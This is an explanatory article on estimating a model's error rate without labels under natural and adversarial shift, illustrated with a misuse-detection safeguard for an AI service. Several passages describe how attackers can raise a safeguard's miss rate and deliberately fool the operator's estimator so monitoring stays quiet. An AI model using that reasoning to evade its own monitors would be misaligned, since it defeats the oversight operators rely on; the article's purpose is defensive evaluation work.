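# Estimating AI performance without labels under natural and adversarial shift

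## What is label-free performance estimation, and what makes a shift adversarial?

Label-free performance estimation means predicting how often a machine-learning model errs on new inputs before anyone has checked its answers. A label is the correct answer for one input, such as whether an email is spam or a borrower defaulted. When labels are available, counting the model's mistakes gives its error rate. A label-free estimator instead uses the new inputs and the model's outputs, usually along with labelled data from an earlier time or another place.

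Operators want such estimates because labels come late, cost too much or never come at all. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a later chargeback, and that a loan takes months to default. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe a model for magnetic resonance images that moves to a hospital with different scanning protocols, which may have no experts to annotate the scans. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) covers detectors that receive unlabelled echoes while their surroundings and background clutter change. In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz,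 Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out that people can label some chatbot queries but never all the possible ones. Privacy is another obstacle for chatbots, since somebody has to read a conversation to label it.

An easy substitute is to monitor the inputs and raise an alarm when they change. Many engineers do this, but Leest and colleagues explain that it works poorly because engineers can infer little about the harm from the size of the change. A broken database join can wipe out a whole group of columns and barely affect the model, while a short delay in updating another column may do serious damage.

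### A safeguard on a million requests a week

"Error rate" can mean several things, and for misuse the choice matters a great deal. Take an AI service that receives 1,000,000 requests a week, of which 1,000 are misuse. A safeguard, here a classifier that scores each request and flags the suspicious ones, catches 90% of the misuse and falsely flags 0.1% of the benign requests. One week then looks like this:

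| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate is the share of misuse that the safeguard fails to flag, which here is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false-flag rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, which is 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built on language models, defines the same two quantities but calls the false-flag rate the false alarm rate.

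Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging this safeguard. The safeguard makes 1,099 mistakes a week, so it is right 99.89% of the time, but a safeguard that flagged nothing would make 1,000 mistakes and be right 99.90% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that when one class is rare, a model can approach 100% accuracy by assigning everything to the common class. If attackers found a way past the safeguard and it stopped catching any misuse, while false flags stayed the same, accuracy would fall only from 99.89% to 99.80%. An estimator of overall accuracy with a typical error of half a percentage point, which would be excellent for most purposes, could not detect that drop.

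For this reason, developers tend to report the two sides separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe biological prompts, up from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.978 for not refusing benign ones, down from 0.989. A single blended score would have hidden the small drop on benign prompts.

Of the two rates, the false-flag rate is much easier to estimate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a deployer can set the flagging threshold from scores on benign traffic alone, which fixes the false-flag rate however common misuse is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did something close to this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, setting the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged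 0.05% of queries during a month on live traffic. That figure includes both harmful and benign queries, and it does not measure how much harmful traffic passed unflagged. In the running example, the 100 misses are among 998,101 unflagged requests, about one in every 10,000, and a reviewer who read only the flagged requests would see none of them.

Precision is the share of flags that are true. In the example it is 900 out of 1,899, or 47%, so most flags are false even though the false-flag rate is tiny. Precision depends heavily on how rare misuse is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 8% for malicious queries in real deployments. At that rate, the same safeguard would raise 72,000 true flags and 920 false ones, for a precision of almost 99%. The example's rate of one in a thousand fits a narrower and more serious category of misuse.

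The running example is also optimistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one detector that ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the running example's rate of 0.1%, its calculated precision is 0.4%.

### Source, target and the ways they differ

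Suppose a clinic trains a model to tell flu from a cold, using last winter's records, which include a laboratory diagnosis for each patient. Last winter's patients are a sample from the *source*, the distribution for which labels exist. This winter's patients, whom nobody has tested, come from the *target*.

*Confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. If it gives a patient an 80% chance of flu, it predicts flu with confidence 0.8. The model is *calibrated* if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration makes label-free estimation look possible. If the model diagnoses 50 patients with confidence 0.9 and another 50 with confidence 0.7, and it is calibrated on those patients, the clinic can work out that about 80 of the 100 diagnoses are correct without testing anyone.

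But a model's calibration depends on the distribution. Engineers calibrate a model on the source distribution, typically by rescaling an overconfident network's outputs until average confidence matches measured accuracy, and it may not stay calibrated on the target. A model can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for each class, which is a problem in misuse traffic, where the rare class is the one that matters. Li and colleagues describe networks that are overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so the two errors offset each other in the average.

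*Covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A retirement home opens near the clinic and its patients get older, but a 75-year-old with a given temperature and cough is as likely to have flu as before. *Label shift* means that the mix of labels changes while the inputs within each label stay the same. An epidemic arrives and many more patients have flu, but flu looks the way it always did. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, write these conditions with $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ for source and target:

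$$\text{covariate shift: } p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{label shift: } p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$$

For covariate shift, they add that every kind of input in the target must also appear in the source. If last winter's records include no 75-year-olds, those records provide no information about that age group to apply to the target.

It can be hard to tell from the inputs alone which condition holds. Leest and colleagues discuss a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less. In that case more of them will cancel, and low activity still means what it did before, so this is covariate shift. Alternatively, a join may have failed, and the system may have filled in zeros for users who listen as much as ever. A recorded zero then no longer signals the same risk, so this is not covariate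 shift. An estimator built for one of these cases can be badly wrong on the other.

### Who chooses the inputs

A *natural shift* is a change in the inputs that arises without regard to the model's errors. The retirement home and the failed join are both examples, since the model's mistakes played no part in causing either. A natural shift may be large and do great harm, but any harm is incidental.

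In an *attack on the model*, somebody chooses inputs to make the model err. This takes some knowledge of the model, though perhaps only a record of which requests it refused. The attacker doesn't care what the operator's dashboards show. If an attack raises the miss rate in the running example from 10% to 50%, it has succeeded, and average confidence may or may not fall at the same time.

In an *attack on the estimator*, the attacker wants the same 500 misses but also tries to keep the estimated miss rate near 10%. To do this, the attacker has to know or guess how the operator computes the estimate. If the operator averages confidence scores, the attacker needs inputs that the model gets wrong with its usual confidence.

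Work on drift detection, a neighbouring field whose tools raise an alarm when data change, made these distinctions some time ago. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three features that separate adversarial drift from ordinary drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use because the adversary studies it first, and the adversary's aim is always to defeat that classifier. They also observe that the adversary tries to hide evidence of the attack, which makes the drift detector a target too. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), on drift in security data, likewise describes samples that an adversary injects to fool the detector.

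Whether a shift is adversarial doesn't depend on what the inputs look like. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns tiny, computed changes to images, but *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used unaltered photographs. The researchers downloaded large numbers of pictures, deleted every one that a pair of standard image classifiers got right, and hand-picked clear images from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left 8,925, a second one for variety left 1,452, and they kept 80. A different network, not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on the finished set, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard images of the same classes. The graduate students who worked on the set could identify about 90% of its images.

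All 80 of those dragonfly pictures were ordinary photographs on a public website. They were an attack only because someone selected them for the errors they caused. Random noise or artificial fog can make a picture look much stranger and can also lower accuracy, but the shift is adversarial only if someone chose it with the model's mistakes in mind.

The same paper has a second dataset that comes closer to an attack on an estimator. A common way to spot unfamiliar inputs is to look for low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered pictures of things outside the classifier's categories and kept only those it labelled with high confidence. On these pictures, detection by confidence did little better than chance, because the selection had removed the pictures with low confidence.

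Developers also choose test cases that models tend to get wrong. OpenAI built one of its test sets for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Similarly, an error rate measured on average traffic may be a poor estimate of the rate when people are searching for failures.

### Why ordinary evaluation breaks down

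In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli trace the difficulty to the assumption of stationarity, which is that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected before deployment. Classical evaluation repeatedly splits the collected data into training and test portions and averages the results. The average predicts performance in operation only if the data are stationary. An intelligent adversary who adapts to the classifier breaks this assumption, because future data then depend on what attackers decide to do, and the designer cannot foresee how many attacks will come or of what kind. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the classical procedure cannot be used to evaluate security.

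One proposed alternative is a what-if analysis. The designer specifies an adversary's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change the data, then works out the best attack that adversary could make. The changes are limited because a misuse request, however disguised, must still get its author something useful. The designer then builds test data altered by that attack and measures the classifier's performance on them. The result depends on the adversary described, and OpenAI's tests show how much the description can matter. One test uses a fixed set of prompts written to defeat earlier models. Another uses attackers that read the model's replies and adjust, and it counts the model as successful only if every attempt fails. If each attempt on the running example's safeguard had an independent 10% chance of success, someone with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the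 time.

Stationarity constantly fails without any adversary, and Biggio and colleagues grant in a footnote that classical evaluation is generally unsuitable under ordinary drift too. Label-free estimators exist because their designers had already stopped assuming stationarity, so Biggio and colleagues' argument, as it stands, does not count against them.

Instead of stationarity, these estimators rely on an assumption about *how* the target may differ from the source. The standard assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. For the clinic, the assumption is a guess about disease and demography. A few dozen laboratory tests can check it, and flu will not change its symptoms in response. People who misuse a service, however, can change their requests once they learn what the safeguard catches. An operator who confirms in March that label shift describes the traffic has learned how attackers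 behaved that month, but the check gives no reason to expect the same behavior in April.

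## How do the estimators work, and what does each assume?

Every label-free estimator needs an assumption about how the target differs from the source, or about how the model behaves on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this is true even if the operator knows the whole source distribution, including labels, and the exact distribution of the target inputs, which is far more than any real operator knows. The only thing missing is $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input in the target. They show that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, if and only if they also determine $p_t(y \mid x)$ uniquely.

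One direction of the proof is simple, because if you know how likely each label is for each input, you can calculate any classifier's error rate. For the other direction, suppose that two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$, A and B, both fit everything the operator knows. Consider a classifier that, wherever A and B differ, picks a label that A gives a lower probability than B does. It errs more often if A is true than if B is, and the operator cannot tell which is true.

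So estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target. But this result covers *arbitrary* classifiers. A and B may give the same error rate for a particular model, or an engineer may have good reason to think that ordinary training won't produce the contrived classifier in the proof. Several estimators rely on the second kind of assumption, which is about the model rather than the shift.

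### One set of inputs, two error rates

Garg and colleagues' illustration uses two overlapping bell curves, but a single yes-or-no feature is enough to make the same point. Suppose half of a safeguard's labelled source requests are misuse. Each request is either long or short, and 90% of the misuse and 30% of the benign requests are long, so 60% of all source requests are long. The safeguard flags every long request and no others. It misses 10% of the misuse and flags 30% of the benign requests, so its overall error rate on the source is 20%.

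In a later week of unlabelled traffic, only 36% is long. Label shift assumes that misuse is still 90% long and benign traffic still 30% long, so misuse must have fallen to 10% of the traffic ($0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$). The safeguard's error rate is then $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 28\%$.

Under covariate shift, the probability of misuse given length stays the same instead. In the source, 75% of long requests and 12.5% of short ones were misuse, so the safeguard is wrong about 25% of long requests and 12.5% of short ones. Its error rate is $0.36 \times 0.25 + 0.64 \times 0.125 = 17\%$.

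| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse as a share of traffic | 10% | 35% |
| Overall error rate | 28% | 17% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 23% |
| False-flag rate | 30% | 14% |

More unlabelled requests wouldn't help, because both explanations fit the 36% perfectly. An operator who won't assume either one can't narrow down the error rate at all. It could be 100%, if all the long requests are now benign and all the short ones are misuse, or 0%, if the reverse is true.

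Of the two assumptions, label shift gives the higher overall error rate but the lower miss rate. Under label shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so the safeguard flags the same share of each class as before, and its miss rate and false-flag rate equal those of the source. Anyone who applies a label-shift estimator to a safeguard therefore assumes that the miss rate hasn't changed and estimates only how much misuse there is.

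Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates in their example differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because one term in the proof has the wrong sign. If 10% of benign requests were long instead of 30%, the safeguard would err equally often on both classes, and the error rate would be 10% under both assumptions. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one case in which the two rates differ.

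### Estimates from the model's confidence

The simplest estimator is *average confidence*, which the clinic used for its 100 diagnoses: the model's mean confidence on the target is its predicted accuracy. With $m$ target inputs, and $f_k(x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to class $k$, the predicted error is

$$\widehat{\text{error}}_t = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_k f_k(x_j).$$

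Using average confidence as the accuracy estimate is right if the two match on the target data, which is a little weaker than requiring calibration. But networks are usually overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reports that average confidence overestimates accuracy.

Their remedy is the *difference of confidences*. Write $\text{AC}_s$ and $\text{AC}_t$ for the average confidence on source and target. The operator measures accuracy on the source, where there are labels, and subtracts the drop in confidence:

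$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_t = \text{accuracy}_s - (\text{AC}_s - \text{AC}_t).$$

Say a model is 90% accurate on the source with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on the target is 88%. Average confidence predicts an error rate of 12%. Difference of confidences subtracts the 7-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy, which gives a predicted accuracy of 83% and an error rate of 17%. This corrects for the model's 5 points of overconfidence on the source, and assumes it is overconfident by the same amount on the target. Guillory and colleagues also have a version that learns from several labelled shifts how many points of accuracy go with each point of confidence, instead of assuming the relation is one-for-one.

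*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose, counts the inputs with low confidence instead of averaging. The operator chooses a score $q(x)$ that tends to be high when the model is right. It can be the model's confidence, or the negative entropy of its output, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one class. Using labelled source data, the operator then finds the threshold $\tau$ at which the share of inputs scoring below it equals the source error rate. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is the predicted error rate:

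$$\text{choose } \tau \text{ so that } \Pr_s[q(x) < \tau] = \text{error}_s, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_t = \Pr_t[q(x) < \tau].$$

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled source inputs wrong, an error rate of 10%. The operator sets the threshold just above the 100 lowest confidence scores, so that 10% of the source inputs fall below it. If 1,800 of 10,000 new unlabelled inputs then fall below the threshold, ATC predicts an error rate of 18%.

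The model made 100 errors on the source inputs, but it may have got some of the 100 inputs below the threshold right. If it got 40 of them right, the other 60 are errors, and the remaining 40 errors are above the threshold. The two 40s match because the operator chose the threshold so that the number of source inputs below it equals the total number of errors. ATC assumes that in the target, too, correct predictions below the threshold equal errors above it. If the model got 700 of the 1,800 low-confidence target inputs right, the estimate is correct only if the model made exactly 700 errors above the threshold. If it made 1,500, the true error rate is $1{,}100 + 1{,}500 = 2{,}600$ out of 10,000, or 26%, but ATC still predicts 18%.

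ATC doesn't need a calibrated model. With two classes, any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences moves the threshold with them, so the estimate stays the same, whereas the average confidence would change. ATC instead relies on errors keeping their places in the confidence ranking.

Garg and colleagues analyse ATC on a simple classifier with two inputs, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. They prove that if the target differs from the source only in how often the second input agrees with the label, ATC's estimate approaches the true error rate as the labelled source sample grows. If the range of the first input shrinks towards the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy. For real networks they have experiments but no comparable proof, and they say that the method must fail on some shifts.

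### Reweighting the labelled data

Confidence methods trust the model's probabilities. *Importance weighting* goes back to the labelled source data and counts each example more or less heavily, so that the source comes to resemble the target. Under covariate shift, Garg and colleagues give the target error exactly as

$$\text{error}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right],$$

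where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is an average over the source and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model errs and 0 when it doesn't. In the example of long and short requests, long ones fell from 60% to 36% of traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.6. Short ones rose from 40% to 64% and get a weight of 1.6. The errors on long requests made up 15% of the source and those on short requests 5%, so the weighted error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 1.6 \times 0.05 = 17\%$, as before.

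Nobody can read off $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ for real text or images. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use a standard workaround. They pool the source and target inputs, train a classifier to tell which pool each input came from, and convert its probabilities into weights:

$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t} \cdot \frac{\hat{p}(\text{target} \mid x)}{\hat{p}(\text{source} \mid x)},$$

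with $n_s$ and $n_t$ for the sizes of the pools. An input that looks much more like target than source gets a large weight. If a group is missing from the source, like the clinic's 75-year-olds, the estimate simply leaves it out.

Białek and colleagues' own method is *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation* (PAPE), which uses the weights to recalibrate the model instead of averaging its past errors. Suppose a safeguard gives the same score to certain requests from a website and certain requests from a programming interface. At that score, 10% of the website requests are misuse and 30% of the others. If the source has equal numbers of each, the score corresponds to a 20% chance of misuse. If 80% of the target requests with that score come from the programming interface, it corresponds to 26%. PAPE fits a weighted curve $c$ from scores to probabilities on the source labels, applies it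 to the target scores, and computes the expected value of whatever metric $m$ the operator wants:

$$\hat{m}_t = \underset{x \sim t}{\text{mean}}\Big[c(f(x))\, m(g(x), 1) + \big(1 - c(f(x))\big)\, m(g(x), 0)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the safeguard's score, $g(x)$ is its decision whether to flag, and the second argument of $m$ is the label, 1 for misuse and 0 for benign. Without the weights, the method would keep the 20%. Białek and colleagues call that version confidence-based performance estimation, and it assumes that the source calibration carries over unchanged.

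They also show that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is no larger than the average calibration error of $c$ on the target. A small calibration error therefore has little effect on the accuracy estimate, but it can greatly change the estimated miss rate for a rare class. The operator estimates the miss rate by summing $c$'s probabilities of misuse over the unflagged requests and dividing by the sum over all requests. In the running example, about one in 10,000 unflagged requests is misuse, so their average probability should be about 0.0001. If $c$ gives an average of 0.0002 instead, the estimated accuracy changes by only 0.01 percentage points, but the estimated misses double to 200 and the miss rate rises from 10% to 18%.

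PAPE's derivation requires covariate shift, and Białek and colleagues acknowledge among the limitations that the method fails without it. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift. Three of the four authors list NannyML, a model-monitoring company, as their affiliation.

#### When the labels shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. They are $w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, the factor by which each class has become more or less common. The operator doesn't know $p_t(y)$, but can recover it from the model's predictions. Garg and colleagues credit the usual method, black-box shift estimation, to Lipton and co-authors (2018). It treats the model as a black box because it needs only its predictions. For each possible prediction $\hat{y}$,

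$$p_t\big(f(x) = \hat{y}\big) = \sum_y w(y)\; p_s\big(f(x) = \hat{y},\, y\big).$$

The left side is how often the model makes that prediction on the target, which can be measured without labels. The joint frequencies on the right come from the source data. This leaves one equation per possible prediction and one unknown weight per class.

In the example, flagged misuse was 45% of the source and flagged benign requests 15%, while unflagged misuse was 5% and unflagged benign requests 35%. The safeguard flags 36% of the target. So

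$$0.45\,w_{\text{misuse}} + 0.15\,w_{\text{benign}} = 0.36, \qquad 0.05\,w_{\text{misuse}} + 0.35\,w_{\text{benign}} = 0.64.$$

The solution is $w_{\text{misuse}} = 0.2$ and $w_{\text{benign}} = 1.8$, so misuse has fallen from 50% of traffic to 10%, and benign requests have risen from 50% to 90%. Applying these weights to the source errors gives $0.2 \times 0.05 + 1.8 \times 0.15 = 28\%$. The equations have a unique solution only if the matrix of source frequencies is invertible. With two classes, it isn't invertible if the safeguard flags misuse and benign requests at the same rate, because the number of flags then doesn't depend on the mix.

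Whenever flags become rarer, this method attributes the change to a fall in misuse and never to a fall in detection.

#### When both shift

Real traffic may not satisfy either assumption, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou weaken them in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). In their example, a data scientist predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, the label and one feature, the customer's state, have shifted together, with more customers leaving in some states and fewer in others. Among customers in a given state who leave, the other features have the same distribution as before, and the same is true of those who stay.

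They call this *sparse joint shift*. The labels and at most $m$ features, with index set $I$, may shift in any way. The remaining features $I^c$ must keep the same distribution once we fix the label and the shifted features:

$$p_s(x_{I^c} \mid x_I, y) = p_t(x_{I^c} \mid x_I, y).$$

With no shifted features, this is label shift. It also covers covariate shift that comes from a few features. Their estimator, SEES, searches for a small set of features $J$ and a weight $w(x_J, y)$ that make the reweighted source match the target inputs as closely as possible:

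$$\min_{J,\,w}\; D\Big(p_t(x),\; \sum_y w(x_J, y)\, p_s(x, y)\Big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions. It then averages the source errors with these weights, and $J$ doubles as an explanation of what has shifted. For discrete features, once $J$ is fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary linear regression on how often combinations of features and predictions occur.

The weaker assumption is enough only if the features that don't shift differ enough between the classes that no class's distribution over them is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, several answers fit the same inputs. In particular, no more than half of the features can shift. If every feature may shift, the assumption rules nothing out and the impossibility result applies again. The method also needs a list of features that someone can divide into shifted and unshifted, such as the fields of a customer database,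 so it doesn't suit a stream of free text.

### Comparing the model with other models

If two competent people give different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement methods apply this to models. In the simplest version, which Garg and colleagues describe under the name *generalized disagreement equality*, engineers train a second model $f'$ on the same source data with different random choices. The predicted error rate is the share of target inputs on which the two disagree:

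$$\widehat{\text{error}}_t = \Pr_t\big[f(x) \neq f'(x)\big].$$

Disagreement equals error, rather than just rising with it, when the models' votes are calibrated. Suppose we train a great many such models, and on some group of inputs 70% of them vote "flu" and 30% vote "cold". If the votes are calibrated, 70% of those patients have flu. A randomly chosen model is wrong if it votes flu and the patient has a cold, or the reverse, which happens with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$. Two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability. But if all the patients have colds, the models still disagree 42% of the time and are wrong 70% of the time. So the method needs the votes of the whole population of models to be calibrated on the target, and training on the source doesn't guarantee that.

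Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, give an inequality that isolates the missing piece. For any checking model $h$,

$$\text{error}_t(f) \;\le\; \Pr_t\big[f(x) \neq h(x)\big] + \text{error}_t(h).$$

The operator can measure the first term on the right, but measuring the second requires labels. If the two models disagree on 8% of the target and the checking model is wrong on 5%, the original model's error rate could be anything from 3% to 13%. Disagreement alone is a good estimate only if the checking model is nearly always right, or if the two models make few of the same mistakes.

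A better checking model therefore helps, and one way to get one is to train on the target inputs. Lee and colleagues build theirs by adapting the deployed model's internal features to the target without using source data. To account for the adapted model's own mistakes, they also check how it answers when they slightly change each input in the direction most likely to change its answer. The "adversarial perturbation" in their title refers to this step of the estimator, not to an attack.

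*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a new group of checking models in each of several rounds, using the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. If too few models in the group agree with the deployed model on a target input, the algorithm marks that input as a probable error and gives it a provisional label different from the deployed model's answer. The next group also trains on these provisional labels, which should help it find more errors. The predicted error rate is the share of target inputs marked after the last round.

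Their guarantee has three conditions: the group of checking models must be right where the deployed model is right, mostly disagree with it on inputs already marked, and be either right or divided on its remaining errors. None of these conditions explicitly mentions the target distribution, which they present as an advantage. But the first and third depend on which target predictions are correct, so an operator can't check them without labels. If all the checking models confidently share one of the deployed model's mistakes, the method doesn't find it.

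*Agreement-on-the-line* uses many models in a different way. For many natural shifts, if you plot models by their accuracy on the source and on the target, the points fall close to a straight line. The agreement rates of pairs of models often fall on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and anyone can measure agreement without labels. The operator fits the second line and uses it in place of the first:

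$$\text{agreement}_t \approx a \cdot \text{agreement}_s + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \widehat{\text{accuracy}}_t = a \cdot \text{accuracy}_s + b.$$

If one pair of models agrees on 92% of the source data and 84% of the target data, and another pair agrees on 88% and 76%, the line through these points has slope 2 and intercept −100 points. A model that is 90% accurate on the source then has a predicted accuracy of 80% on the target. In practice, engineers usually transform the rates before fitting the line. The method assumes that accuracy also follows a line under this shift, and that it is the same line. The agreement rates can't confirm this because they only show whether agreement follows a line.

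### Measuring how far the traffic has moved

Another approach starts from the idea that accuracy falls as the target moves further from the source. Guillory and colleagues test several versions of it. The operator collects a number of shifted datasets that do have labels, and measures how far each lies from the source and how much accuracy drops on it. A regression $R$ then links the two by minimising

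$$\sum_{T} \big(R(d_T) - \Delta_T\big)^2,$$

where $d_T$ is the distance of dataset $T$ from the source and $\Delta_T$ is the drop in accuracy. When unlabelled traffic arrives, the operator measures its distance and reads off the predicted drop. If datasets at distances 2, 4 and 6 had drops of 5, 10 and 15 points, traffic at distance 5 would have a predicted drop of 12.5 points.

Distance-based estimators usually compare the model's internal features on the two datasets. Common measures are the Fréchet distance, which compares the features' means and covariances, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the features, and how well a classifier can tell the datasets apart. All of them need labelled examples of earlier shifts and assume that accuracy will fall as much per unit of distance under the new shift as it did under the old ones. Guillory and colleagues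 found that regressions fitted to these distances on synthetic shifts did not reliably predict accuracy on natural shifts. As with the drift alarms described earlier, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm.

*Projection Norm* measures distance between models instead of between datasets. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, have the deployed model label the target inputs with its own predictions. They then take a fresh copy of the pretrained network from which the deployed model started and train it on those labels. Finally, they compare its parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ with the parameters $\hat{\theta}_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference model trained in the same way on source data:

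$$\text{ProjNorm} = \lVert \hat{\theta}_{\text{ref}} - \tilde{\theta} \rVert_2.$$

The idea is that the target inputs can teach the new model only the part of what the deployed model learned that is relevant to them. If the target overlaps little with the source, the new model learns less and the two models' parameters end up further apart. The operator needs a regression on labelled shifts to convert this distance into an error rate. The method performs worse with fewer than about 1,000 inputs. Any difference between source and target increases the distance, so the method tends to overpredict errors when the shift makes the task easier.

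Yu and colleagues justify the extra training with an argument about linear models that applies to anything that looks only at outputs. Suppose the true relation between inputs and answers is a vector $\theta_\star$, and the model has learned the part $P\theta_\star$ that lies in the directions in which the training inputs vary. If $\tilde{X}$ contains the $m$ target inputs, the model's outputs and its average squared error are

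$$\text{outputs} = \tilde{X}P\theta_\star, \qquad \text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{m}\lVert \tilde{X}(I - P)\theta_\star \rVert_2^2.$$

The loss depends on what the model hasn't learned, which doesn't affect its outputs. If the target data starts to vary in a direction that never varied in training, the loss grows but the outputs don't change, so no calculation from the outputs can reveal the increase. The new direction does affect a model newly trained on the target inputs. Yu and colleagues show that the loss lies between two multiples of the squared Projection Norm under three assumptions: the same $\theta_\star$ must hold in source and target, the parts of $\theta_\star$ that each dataset covers must be equally large, and the two datasets must share their main directions of variation but none of the minor ones.

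Average confidence, difference of confidences, ATC and black-box shift estimation all share this blind spot because they use only the model's outputs on the target data. Running several of them side by side therefore adds less than it appears to. On one image task, the estimation errors of average confidence and ATC were correlated at 0.98, while those of Projection Norm had a slight negative correlation with both. However, methods that train on the traffic, such as Projection Norm, need access to the requests themselves, which privacy may rule out, while the others can work from a log of scores.

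### An upper bound instead of an estimate

All the methods so far produce point estimates. If ATC predicts an error rate of 18% from 10,000 inputs, the operator can attach a margin of about 0.75 percentage points for sampling error, but that margin doesn't account for the possibility that ATC's assumption is false. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), Rosenfeld and Garg object that such estimates are accurate on average over many shifts but don't show whether any particular estimate is accurate. They want an upper bound on the error rate that almost certainly holds.

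They start from an identity. For two labelling rules $h$ and $h'$, define the *disagreement discrepancy* as how much more often they disagree on the target than on the source:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \Pr_t[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_s[h(x) \neq h'(x)].$$

If $h'$ is the true labelling rule $y^*$, then disagreement is simply error, so the deployed model $f$ satisfies $\text{error}_t(f) = \text{error}_s(f) + \Delta(f, y^*)$. The operator doesn't know $y^*$ but can search for a pessimistic substitute. Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic*, a simple linear classifier on the network's internal features or outputs, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. If even the critic can't disagree much on the target without also disagreeing on the source, then no simple truth would make the model very wrong. Their assumption is that the true labels are no worse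 than the critic: $\Delta(f, y^*) \le \Delta(f, h')$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error}_t(f) \;\le\; \widehat{\text{error}}_s(f) + \hat{\Delta}(f, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_s + 4n_t)\,\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_s n_t}},$$

where the hats mark quantities measured on samples of size $n_s$ and $n_t$.

Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of the source and 28% of the target, a discrepancy of 25 points. With 10,000 inputs on each side and 95% probability, the last term adds 2.7 points, so the target error is at most about 38%. This bound is much less precise than ATC's estimate of 18%, but it is also a weaker claim.

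Older bounds of this type consider the worst pair of classifiers in a family, and they usually put the maximum error at 100%, which is valid but uninformative. Rosenfeld and Garg get tighter bounds by considering only the deployed model and by not guarding against the worst possible true labels. They state that the target inputs and true labels "are not chosen adversarially" with respect to the model. This assumption is reasonable when a model moves to a new hospital but doubtful when someone is misusing it.

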